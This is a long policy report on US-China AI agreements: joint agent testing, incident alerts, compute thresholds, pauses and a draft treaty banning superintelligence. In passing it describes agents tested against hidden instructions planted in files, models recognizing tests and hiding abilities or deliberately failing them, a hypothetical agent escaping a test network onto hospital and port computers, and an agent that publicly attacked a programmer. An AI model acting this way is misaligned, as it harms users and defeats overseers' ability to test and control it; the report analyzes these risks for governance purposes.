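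Whether the United States would keep its lead under an agreement depends on the kind of limit. A fixed ceiling on capability would let China catch up, because American companies would have to stop at the ceiling while Chinese companies kept advancing toward it. A limit on the speed of progress would not necessarily do so. If China were six months behind and both countries halved their rate of progress, China would need a year to reach the current American level. The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model works more like a ceiling. A company that is behind keeps racing, while the leader may have to stop and wait, giving up its lead because keeping it is too dangerous.

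A second reply is that the lead may be worth less than it seems. Bauschard asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should outweigh factories, energy and alliances. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a race could end in an American defeat, a war or a loss of control over AI. They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American push to get there first could provoke China to compete.

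### Would China cheat?

Senators Banks and Blumenthal both distrust China. In the first version of the game, that distrust is decisive in whether to negotiate, because a country that could cheat secretly always would. In the second version, a country has no reason to cheat if it trusts the other.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it is "far from perfect", as long as each side remains confident enough that the other is showing restraint. They also think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, although how well outsiders could detect one is a separate technical question.

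Another of their examples shows how racing can still be rational. Suppose U.S. officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China builds one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they would choose to build. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese system to 5% would reverse that choice, even though China might still cheat. The decision therefore depends on how much an agreement would change the odds and whether officials believe the estimates.

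### Who would gain from the rules?

Global rules could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot, and a treaty that favored them would be harder to correct than an ordinary regulation. The usual reply is that strict rules should apply only to the largest training projects, which few companies can afford. That would exempt most small companies, but not necessarily a new competitor trying to catch up with the leaders.

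Rules could also hold back useful technology or give governments too much power. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, has questioned how authoritarian a world with a pause treaty would have to be, according to Dugan. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI development would be infeasible. They propose covering only superintelligence projects, which would leave medical software and most businesses alone. But if developers learned to train superintelligent systems with much less computing power, or across many small sites, inspectors would have to look in many more places, which would make Ball's concern more serious.

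China could use talks to seek concessions on chips. Chinese critics of Amodei's essay objected to its combining cooperation on safety with restrictions on computing power, so Beijing would probably raise the subject. The United States can refuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls," and tighter chip restrictions did not derail the September summit. But China might ask for much more in return for a binding cap, and an American president might reasonably decide to trade some chips for one.

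### Safety without an agreement

The United States might get more safety from domestic rules and a larger lead than from an international agreement. *America First*, an essay on Substack, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore set the pace alone. The AI Futures Project says that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because they would have weaker American models to draw on. If so, a slowdown at home would shrink the American lead less than opponents fear. A larger lead would also help, because a country two years ahead can use one of those years to work on safety.

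This approach works only while the U.S. lead lasts, and trying to extend that lead may push China to develop AI faster. It also does nothing about a Chinese system that escapes control. But the United States can adopt domestic rules and negotiate at the same time, and Rendall and colleagues recommend doing both.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a harsher alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Major powers can already threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks. If each expects the others to sabotage any bid for dominance, they may all hold back. Hendrycks and his colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence and say they do not advocate attacks.

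In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such threats could slow both sides but doubt that they could stop AI progress permanently. Escalation is the bigger problem, because if companies learned to protect their systems against cyberattacks and other sabotage, a government would have to threaten missile strikes on data centers instead. Deterrence also requires each side to know which projects the other would attack. Governments would be safer settling that in advance, which would require negotiation.

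## Could countries test powerful AI systems together and warn each other of accidents?

Countries can test powerful AI systems together and warn each other of accidents, and some friendly countries already run joint tests on a small scale. Agreements to do these things are the least demanding kind on frontier AI, because every country stays free to build what it likes. But governments are reluctant to share their tests of AI systems' weapons and hacking skills, and they have not yet agreed which accidents they would report.

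### How a shared test works

Governments that want to test AI together have to choose which dangers to test for, agree on a method, run the tests, compare the results and decide what to publish. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission did this in a 2025 exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led the work on hacking.

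*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The testers took most of their fraud and leak tasks from public collections. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful requests and ignore the hidden instructions. The tools only simulated actions such as sending money, so a failure hurt nobody. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, and the participants translated the whole set from English into eight other languages.

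Singapore ran the main tests on two models, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. Two other AI models scored the agents' behavior, and people fluent in each language checked the scores.

The agents did badly in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. One model passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language, and the other passed about 35%. In an earlier joint test of ordinary chat conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks, but a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may well be less safe when it can act.

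The scores were also unreliable. The AI judges disagreed with the human checkers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were more lenient. If people passed an agent on 40 of 100 tasks, and a judge disagreed with them on 23 tasks by being more lenient each time, the judge's pass rate would be 63%. Two governments could then publish pass rates of 40% and 63% for the same agent doing the same things.

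In the hacking tests, the agents ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their hacking ability may have been higher than their scores. The institutes ran the exercise mainly to find problems like these rather than to see which model did best. They published their findings but replaced the models' names with labels such as "Model A" and "Model B."

### What has to stay secret

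*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the British and American institutes know by how safely they could share it with friendly governments. The table gives the main examples.

| Advice | Information | Main worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share by default | Standards for tests, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Little |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, test results for released models, forecasts of what AI will be able to do | Criminals could learn from them, and companies might object |
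| Keep back | Model parameters, access to unreleased models, test results before release, reports of break-ins at AI companies | Thieves or rival states could use them to catch up or attack |

An institute without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill for access to their AI systems. If it shared their secrets, they could end that access.

Tests of reliability are the easiest to share. A test might check whether a model gives the same correct medical advice in French and Korean, and its questions are safe for anyone to read. A test for skill with biological weapons needs an answer key that would help someone make one. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, using techniques that a terrorist could copy. A realistic hacking test might reveal weak points in a country's own power grid. Even the score alone can help a rival by showing which abilities are now possible.

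*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) accordingly rates joint evaluations as harder for rivals than writing common procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. The agent exercise avoided most of the difficulty because its hacking tests were public and used open models. It is therefore weak evidence that even allies could share tests of the most dangerous abilities in unreleased models.

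The United States and China plan to start with easier forms of cooperation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent mentioned "best practices" for testing in November. The two countries could exchange these without showing each other dangerous test questions or unreleased models.

### The network of government institutes

The agent exercise was the third run by a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

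Britain and the United States had also agreed to build a common approach to safety testing and to explore exchanges of staff, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists their 2024 reports on joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those tests came closer to what an agreement on frontier AI would need, because both governments examined the new models before their public release.

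The American role in the network's own tests has shrunk. The U.S. institute led the 2024 pilot with Britain and Singapore, but it did not take part in the agent exercise or in the second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes. In between, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

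CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Members confirmed a new mandate and a new name there, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported. Britain coordinates the network. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in it. The United States may have stayed partly because the network studies how to measure AI, which gives an administration opposed to global governance little to object to.

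### Would one country accept another's results?

A more ambitious arrangement is mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. A company could then test a model once and satisfy several countries. American and European aviation regulators do this for much of their work on new aircraft. The arrangement depends on each side continuing to trust the other's testers. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, the European regulator carried out its own review before letting the plane fly again.

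For AI, governments would first need common testing methods. The network completed its first guide to good practice in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to show its full ability.

Some members would also need more testing capacity of their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published records of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. It found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them, though either may have preferred other work. A government that only translates tasks and checks answers has to trust others with the rest of the testing, which can be risky. In the agent exercise, automated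 scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya was responsible for Kiswahili.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a political commitment that covers both outside testing and incident alerts. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Others could still sign. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI.

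The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the discussion. Some leading American companies have therefore made commitments to foreign governments that their own government has not joined.

Developers promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." That wording gives a company wide discretion to decide that a test isn't appropriate. They also promised to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The signers agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format and to create a public collection of those results.

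The promises on alerts are looser. The signers see value in classifying incidents the same way and in quickly sharing news of serious cyberattacks, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. They promised only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for this. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacked force. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian version omits that word.

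### When should a government send a warning?

A channel for reporting AI incidents can be as simple as two offices connected by a secure line. Governments that want one, such as the United States and China, have to agree on what should trigger a notice, what it should contain, how soon to send it and what the receiver should do with it.

Existing laws mostly use harm as the trigger for a warning. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A warning that waits for such harm comes late, because a company may know that someone has stolen its model long before the thief uses it.

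Gomez and colleagues propose three triggers that would apply before anyone is hurt:

- an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- someone copies a model's parameters out of the developer's control
- the developer loses control of a system

The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox. A near miss would trigger a milder alert if it revealed a weakness that other systems might share. Officials would also group small incidents with the same cause, because thousands of minor harms can add up to a serious one.

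The researchers tried their rules on ten cases. Under the rules, a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI warranted an international response, and an AI agent that researched and publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code warranted an alert. The rules excluded military targeting systems because existing regulations exempt them, so two governments that fear each other's military AI would need to cover it separately.

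Developers usually see the danger first but have the least reason to report it. Governments can only pass on warnings they receive, so an international channel works much better if each country requires its companies to report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' reporting systems partly by whether companies have a legal duty to report and whether that duty covers near misses.

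The European Union's code of practice gives AI developers two days to tell regulators about serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Malicious software can spread around the world in minutes, so governments would have to warn each other within hours, while much was still unknown. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Governments could adopt the same principle, since officials who expect blame or a bill for damages may delay a warning.

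### What nuclear warnings can teach

The Soviet Union did not promptly tell its neighbors about the April 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and workers in Sweden detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to immediately notify any others that a release of radiation might affect and to tell them the accident's time, place and nature. The country then provides details such as the likely cause and the protective measures taken as they become available. Each member keeps a contact point open day and night. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

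An AI version could copy most of this, but AI accidents could be harder to detect and track than radiation leaks. Instruments abroad can detect radiation, which makes a cover-up risky, and governments can tell from the wind who is in danger. If a laboratory lost control of an AI agent, foreign governments might never learn of it, and the agent could reach any country with an internet connection.

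Hotlines solve the narrower problem of slow communication between governments. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, which gave leaders time to translate and think. Neither country was required to use it, but in a 1971 agreement they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

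A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. An agreement on AI incidents could make unanswered calls less likely by naming the offices responsible for answering, requiring a quick reply and testing the line regularly.

Governments could also give notice of planned events, as some do before missile tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China tell each other in advance about training runs and releases above an agreed size. Each year they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems that leave out parameters and algorithms. This would make surprises less likely, but it would mean asking companies to reveal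 their plans to a competitor's government.

### An agent escapes on a Friday night

Imagine an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a simulated network, but someone has left an internet connection open. The agent, still trying to finish its task, moves onto rented servers and breaks into computers at a hospital in Poland and a port in China. Two hours later, the company notices and shuts off the model, but programs the agent installed keep running.

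At this point, nobody knows of any harm. If companies had to report only harm, this one could spend the weekend investigating. A five-day deadline would give it until Wednesday to report. If companies also had to report any loss of control, it would call the U.S. government that night, and an official would warn China through the incident channel and Poland through ordinary cybersecurity contacts.

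The first notice should be short. It could list the time of the escape, the agent's task, the internet addresses the agent used, the software flaws it exploited, what the company has done so far and what is still unknown. It would not need to include the model's parameters or the contents of the test. Engineers in Poland and China could then block the addresses, fix the flaws and search for intruders. Anything they reported back would help the company find the remaining programs.

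Without a notice, the port's engineers would see an attack coming from American servers, and Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the U.S. government. They might suspect a cover story even with a notice, but a notice that arrived before they discovered the break-in would be much easier to believe than one sent after they complained.

If the United States sent the notice, China would learn that an American company has an agent this capable, and Chinese hackers could use the flaws against targets that had not yet fixed them. Officials in Washington might argue about this for hours while the programs spread. Agreeing beforehand on what a notice must include would shorten the delay. The channel also wouldn't help a third country if nobody realized the agent had reached its computers.

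### When a model recognizes the test, or fails it

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and may then behave better than they would in real use or hide what they can do. UK AISI's account of the agent exercise recommends realistic tasks and tools partly because they may make the simulation harder for models to recognize.

Sharing tests can make this problem worse. If governments put their tests in a public collection, as the Paris Call's signers plan to do with some of theirs, the questions may end up in the data companies use to train the next models. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends openness about methods but would withhold dangerous test content and successful ways of getting around safeguards. Keeping questions secret makes them useful for longer but gives other countries less chance to check the test.

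Even a sound test does not oblige anyone to act on a bad result. A government could ban the release of models that fail, but that would be a form of licensing and would require legal powers that joint testing does not create. Nothing in the agent exercise would have stopped a developer from releasing a model, even if the testers had found that it could shut down a power grid. The institutes also did not publish the models' names, so customers could not use the results to avoid the ones that did worst.

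## Could countries license or limit the training of the most powerful systems?

Countries could license or limit the training of the most powerful AI systems, but no international agreement does so yet. The European Union and China already have rules that an agreement could build on. Proposals for going further range from shared licensing standards to a ban on superintelligence. Each must specify which systems it covers, and most use a compute threshold, which is easy to measure but goes out of date quickly.

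### What Europe and China already require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments regulate AI computing, calls the Act the most concrete threshold-based regulation now in place.

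The Act doesn't require a company to get permission before training or releasing a large model, so it isn't a licensing system. It exempts AI systems sold only for military, defense or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions in other countries' laws. If an agreement between the United States and China copied that exemption, it would leave out the systems that each country probably fears most in the other's hands.

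China's rules depend on public release rather than size. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion and register it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. Officials test the model before registering it, so registration works much like a license to release. Many of the tests check for forbidden political content, which has little to do with loss of control. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, however powerful.

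An agreement could require both notice of large training runs, as in Europe, and official approval before release, as in China. The United States would have to change the most, since no federal law requires either. President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Which developers would a threshold catch?

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for the Nvidia H100, a common data center chip in 2025. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take

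10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and adds the cost of renting the chips at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

| Training compute | Chip-days | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 290 | 3 | $14,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 320 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 3,200 | $14 million |
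| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 320,000 | $1.4 billion |

Rent is only part of the cost, since developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would catch only governments and companies that can spend well over $100 million on one model. A threshold of 10²⁴ would also catch many start-ups and perhaps some university groups. As of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

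Proposals differ widely on how much training to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give a number. Those four would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Based on the table above, a training run would cost $1.4 million at the lowest limit and $1.4 billion at the highest. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the choice of limit depends on how much risk governments will accept.

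Two of the four proposals also limit how fast a group of connected chips may calculate. The stricter limit is 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years, so other countries would have a long time to notice it.

Governments would ideally regulate models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Governments can apply a compute threshold before a dangerous ability appears, and officials can calculate whether a planned training run exceeds it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds for these reasons but acknowledges that they measure risk only indirectly.

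### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The computing needed to train a model of a given ability would fall from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴ in about four years at the low estimate, or just over a year at the high one. A fixed computing threshold that covered only the largest companies when governments agreed to it could soon miss start-ups building equally capable models.

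Governments can lower the compute threshold, but each reduction brings more developers under the rule and makes it harder to enforce. If one ordinary graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute limits would probably be useless.

A limit on training also misses the computing a model does afterward, when it can produce many answers and choose the best, or work through a problem at length before replying. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that does much more computing per answer. None of the existing regimes reviewed in the paper sets a threshold for this kind of computing. The paper also describes three other ways to stay under a training limit: adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing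 model. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

One possible fix is to count the computing used both to train a model and to produce its answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. With both weights set to 1, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations that uses 10¹³ per answer would score 26 + 13 = 39. So would one trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10¹⁵ per answer. But after a model's release, users can decide how long it works on each answer, so an official who approved the second model at a lower setting could not be sure its score would stay the same.

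According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, AI researcher Sara Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." One reply is that researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so limits on computing might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines those limits. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found only modest support for this idea. About half of the past innovations it studied would have been possible with eight H100 chips.

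A more practical reply is to make the threshold easy to change. The European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a new law. An international agreement would need a similar procedure, because the threshold would nearly always be out of date if every change required another two-thirds vote in the Senate. But senators might hesitate to give foreign officials a say in tightening American obligations, and could insist on a U.S. veto over any change.

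### Licenses at home, certificates for countries

Under the lightest binding scheme, each country would license its own AI developers according to a common standard, and an international organization would check each country's licensing and certify the countries that did it properly. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones and refuse to sell them AI chips.

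Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. Those countries have a strong reason to improve, because access to American airports is valuable.

The penalty could be harder to apply to AI. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an unlicensed model to design a car part. Governments could more easily block online AI services and chip sales, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so China would have little reason to seek a certificate unless certification eased those restrictions. Many members of Congress would object to easing them.

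The later review *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a treaty requiring rigorous oversight of AI development above a set threshold of computing power, including audits of models and of companies' information security, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary on an online forum. Overseeing only the largest models could be an easier first step than certifying a country's whole system of AI regulation.

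Licensing restricts useful research less than the stricter options do, because it bans nothing in advance. A company that wants to train a model for drug discovery can apply and explain its safeguards. The main drawback is delay, since a six-month review is a long wait in a field where companies release new models every few weeks. A high licensing threshold would spare most small companies this delay.

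Licensing also means the treaty doesn't have to define a forbidden system, since examiners can judge each model individually. But they still need a standard for refusing a license. If the standard were only that a model must be "safe," an American examiner and a Chinese one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The organization that certifies countries would then have to decide whether one examiner was being lax or had just made a different judgment.

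### Red lines

A red line forbids a particular use of AI or a particular ability, whatever the size of the model. Governments could agree, for example, not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, or not to let anyone build AI with certain abilities. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines on abilities. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Another was that none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

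Limits on use would barely affect research, because a model barred from one use could still be used for everything else. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This promise would cost companies almost nothing, and both governments could make it as a political commitment. But it would not stop an AI system from launching such an attack without anyone's permission.

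Limits on abilities deal with that danger but interfere more with research. A model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help someone make a virus more dangerous, so a strict red line could keep useful biology tools off the market. Governments could instead allow the ability but restrict access to approved laboratories, which would be closer to licensing.

A rule against AI systems copying themselves without approval would be harder to apply than it looks, because ordinary software copies itself all the time, for example when a company adds servers to handle more customers. The rule would have to define approval, including whether one general instruction from an engineer is enough. Governments could settle such questions by agreeing on a test, such as whether a model can copy its parameters out of a sealed network within a day. However, a model that recognized the test might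 deliberately fail it.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is an encouraging precedent because it banned a new weapon by defining it narrowly, as a laser specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the protocol doesn't try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. That is a bigger gap for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. An agreement on red lines would therefore have to state whether a company that crosses one by accident must delete the model, lock it away or try to remove the banned ability.

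### A mutual pause

In a mutual pause, the United States and China would both stop training models above a certain size for an agreed time. Seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to consider one in a September letter, but they did not specify a size threshold or an end date.

A pause is easier to define than a red line because a compute threshold can mark what has to stop. A badly chosen threshold would also do less damage if it lasted only a year or two. But during a pause in training, companies could still improve AI by adapting old models or running them for longer, and the two governments would have to decide whether to restrict those activities as well.

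The team behind the draft treaty estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that bound no other country might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the two countries could make a short pause work by themselves and would need others for a long one.

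Ending a pause could be dangerous because factories would have kept making AI chips, and companies might restart with several times as many as before. If the supply of chips doubled every year, for example, there would be eight times as many after a three-year pause. AI could then improve suddenly, leaving people little time to react. To reduce this risk, governments could limit chip production during the pause or raise the threshold in small steps afterward.

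The complaint about frozen research is stronger against a pause than against licensing, because a pause also stops companies with good safeguards. Anthropic's Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He prefers "pacing," which would slow progress without halting training. His outline for American legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

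Pacing would preserve more research, but the speed of progress is harder to measure than the size of a training run. Governments could, for instance, let the largest permitted run triple in size each year. Algorithms would also keep improving, so models' abilities would grow faster than they would from larger runs alone.

Supporters of a pause reply that researchers would still have plenty to study. Amodei argued in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he considered the existing models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He was arguing for slowing down, but his reasoning also applies to a pause, provided researchers can keep using existing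 models.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the desire for profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A binding pause would ease the commercial pressure, but Trump would have to agree to it.

### A treaty to ban superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence is the strictest option. Legislators in both the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban it, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Sanders and Casar introduced the American bill. Others have drafted treaties, including Miotti (2023), whose proposal in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban all AI development above an agreed amount of computing and call for negotiations to set up an agency to enforce the ban.

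Four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. The table lists its main provisions. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

| Article | Main provisions |
| --- | --- |
| I | No member builds superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory do so. Members help, or at least do not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. |
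| II and IV | Training above 10²⁴ operations is illegal. From 10²² to 10²⁴, developers need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10²², they need none. |
| III | A council, at first only the United States and China, makes decisions by consensus. A technical body does the daily work. |
| V | Within 120 days, members move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. |
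| VI | Members may normally buy AI chips, but outsiders normally may not. The council can cap chip production. |
| VII | Inspectors check how facilities use their chips. Owners switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. |
| VIII | Members restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, much cheaper to train or harder to monitor. |
| IX and X | National agencies enforce the research rules. Members protect whistleblowers and accept inspections at short notice. |
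| XI | A member accused of cheating acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. |
| XII | Members may use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force to stop a superintelligence project. |
| XIII | The technical body may test new models to decide whether the thresholds should change. |
| XIV | Basic changes need the council's consensus. Members review the agreement every three years. |
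| XV | A member gives 12 months' notice before leaving. |

The limits on training and on chips support each other. The authors calculate that someone with 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. (The earlier calculation gives about five years because it assumes more precise, slower arithmetic.) Someone secretly using a few chips could therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden one would take years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limits would affect hardly any hobbyists.

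The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download some of them. The lower cap is meant to stop people from making the downloaded copies much more capable.

The exceptions are fairly broad. People could keep using existing AI models, and companies would still own their chips even if they had to move them. The technical body could allow training runs above 10²⁴ operations for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. Research on applications such as drug discovery and climate modeling would stay legal. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the proposal would not exempt the military or intelligence agencies, but inspections of their data centers would be less intrusive.

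### Could the ban define what it forbids?

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft treats any unauthorized development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and an inspector would only have to count the operations used in training.

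Older arms control agreements also relied on numerical limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so neither side had to define a dangerous warhead. But the treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

A fixed limit on training computation also catches harmless systems. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that millions of people have used without catastrophe, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed limit. The proposal deliberately sets the limit low, to leave a margin for better algorithms and because setting it too high could be disastrous. That reasoning makes sense if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, but it will not persuade someone who considers that far-fetched.

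### What the ban would do to research

The objection that limits would block useful research is strongest here, and the authors accept much of it. They write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits. The research restrictions in Article VIII would cover work on more efficient AI chips, which could save a great deal of electricity, and new training methods that might improve medical models as well as dangerous ones.

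They argue that the ban would fail without these restrictions. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. A single discovery could also undo years of planning. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is about as much as nearly two years of progress at that rate.

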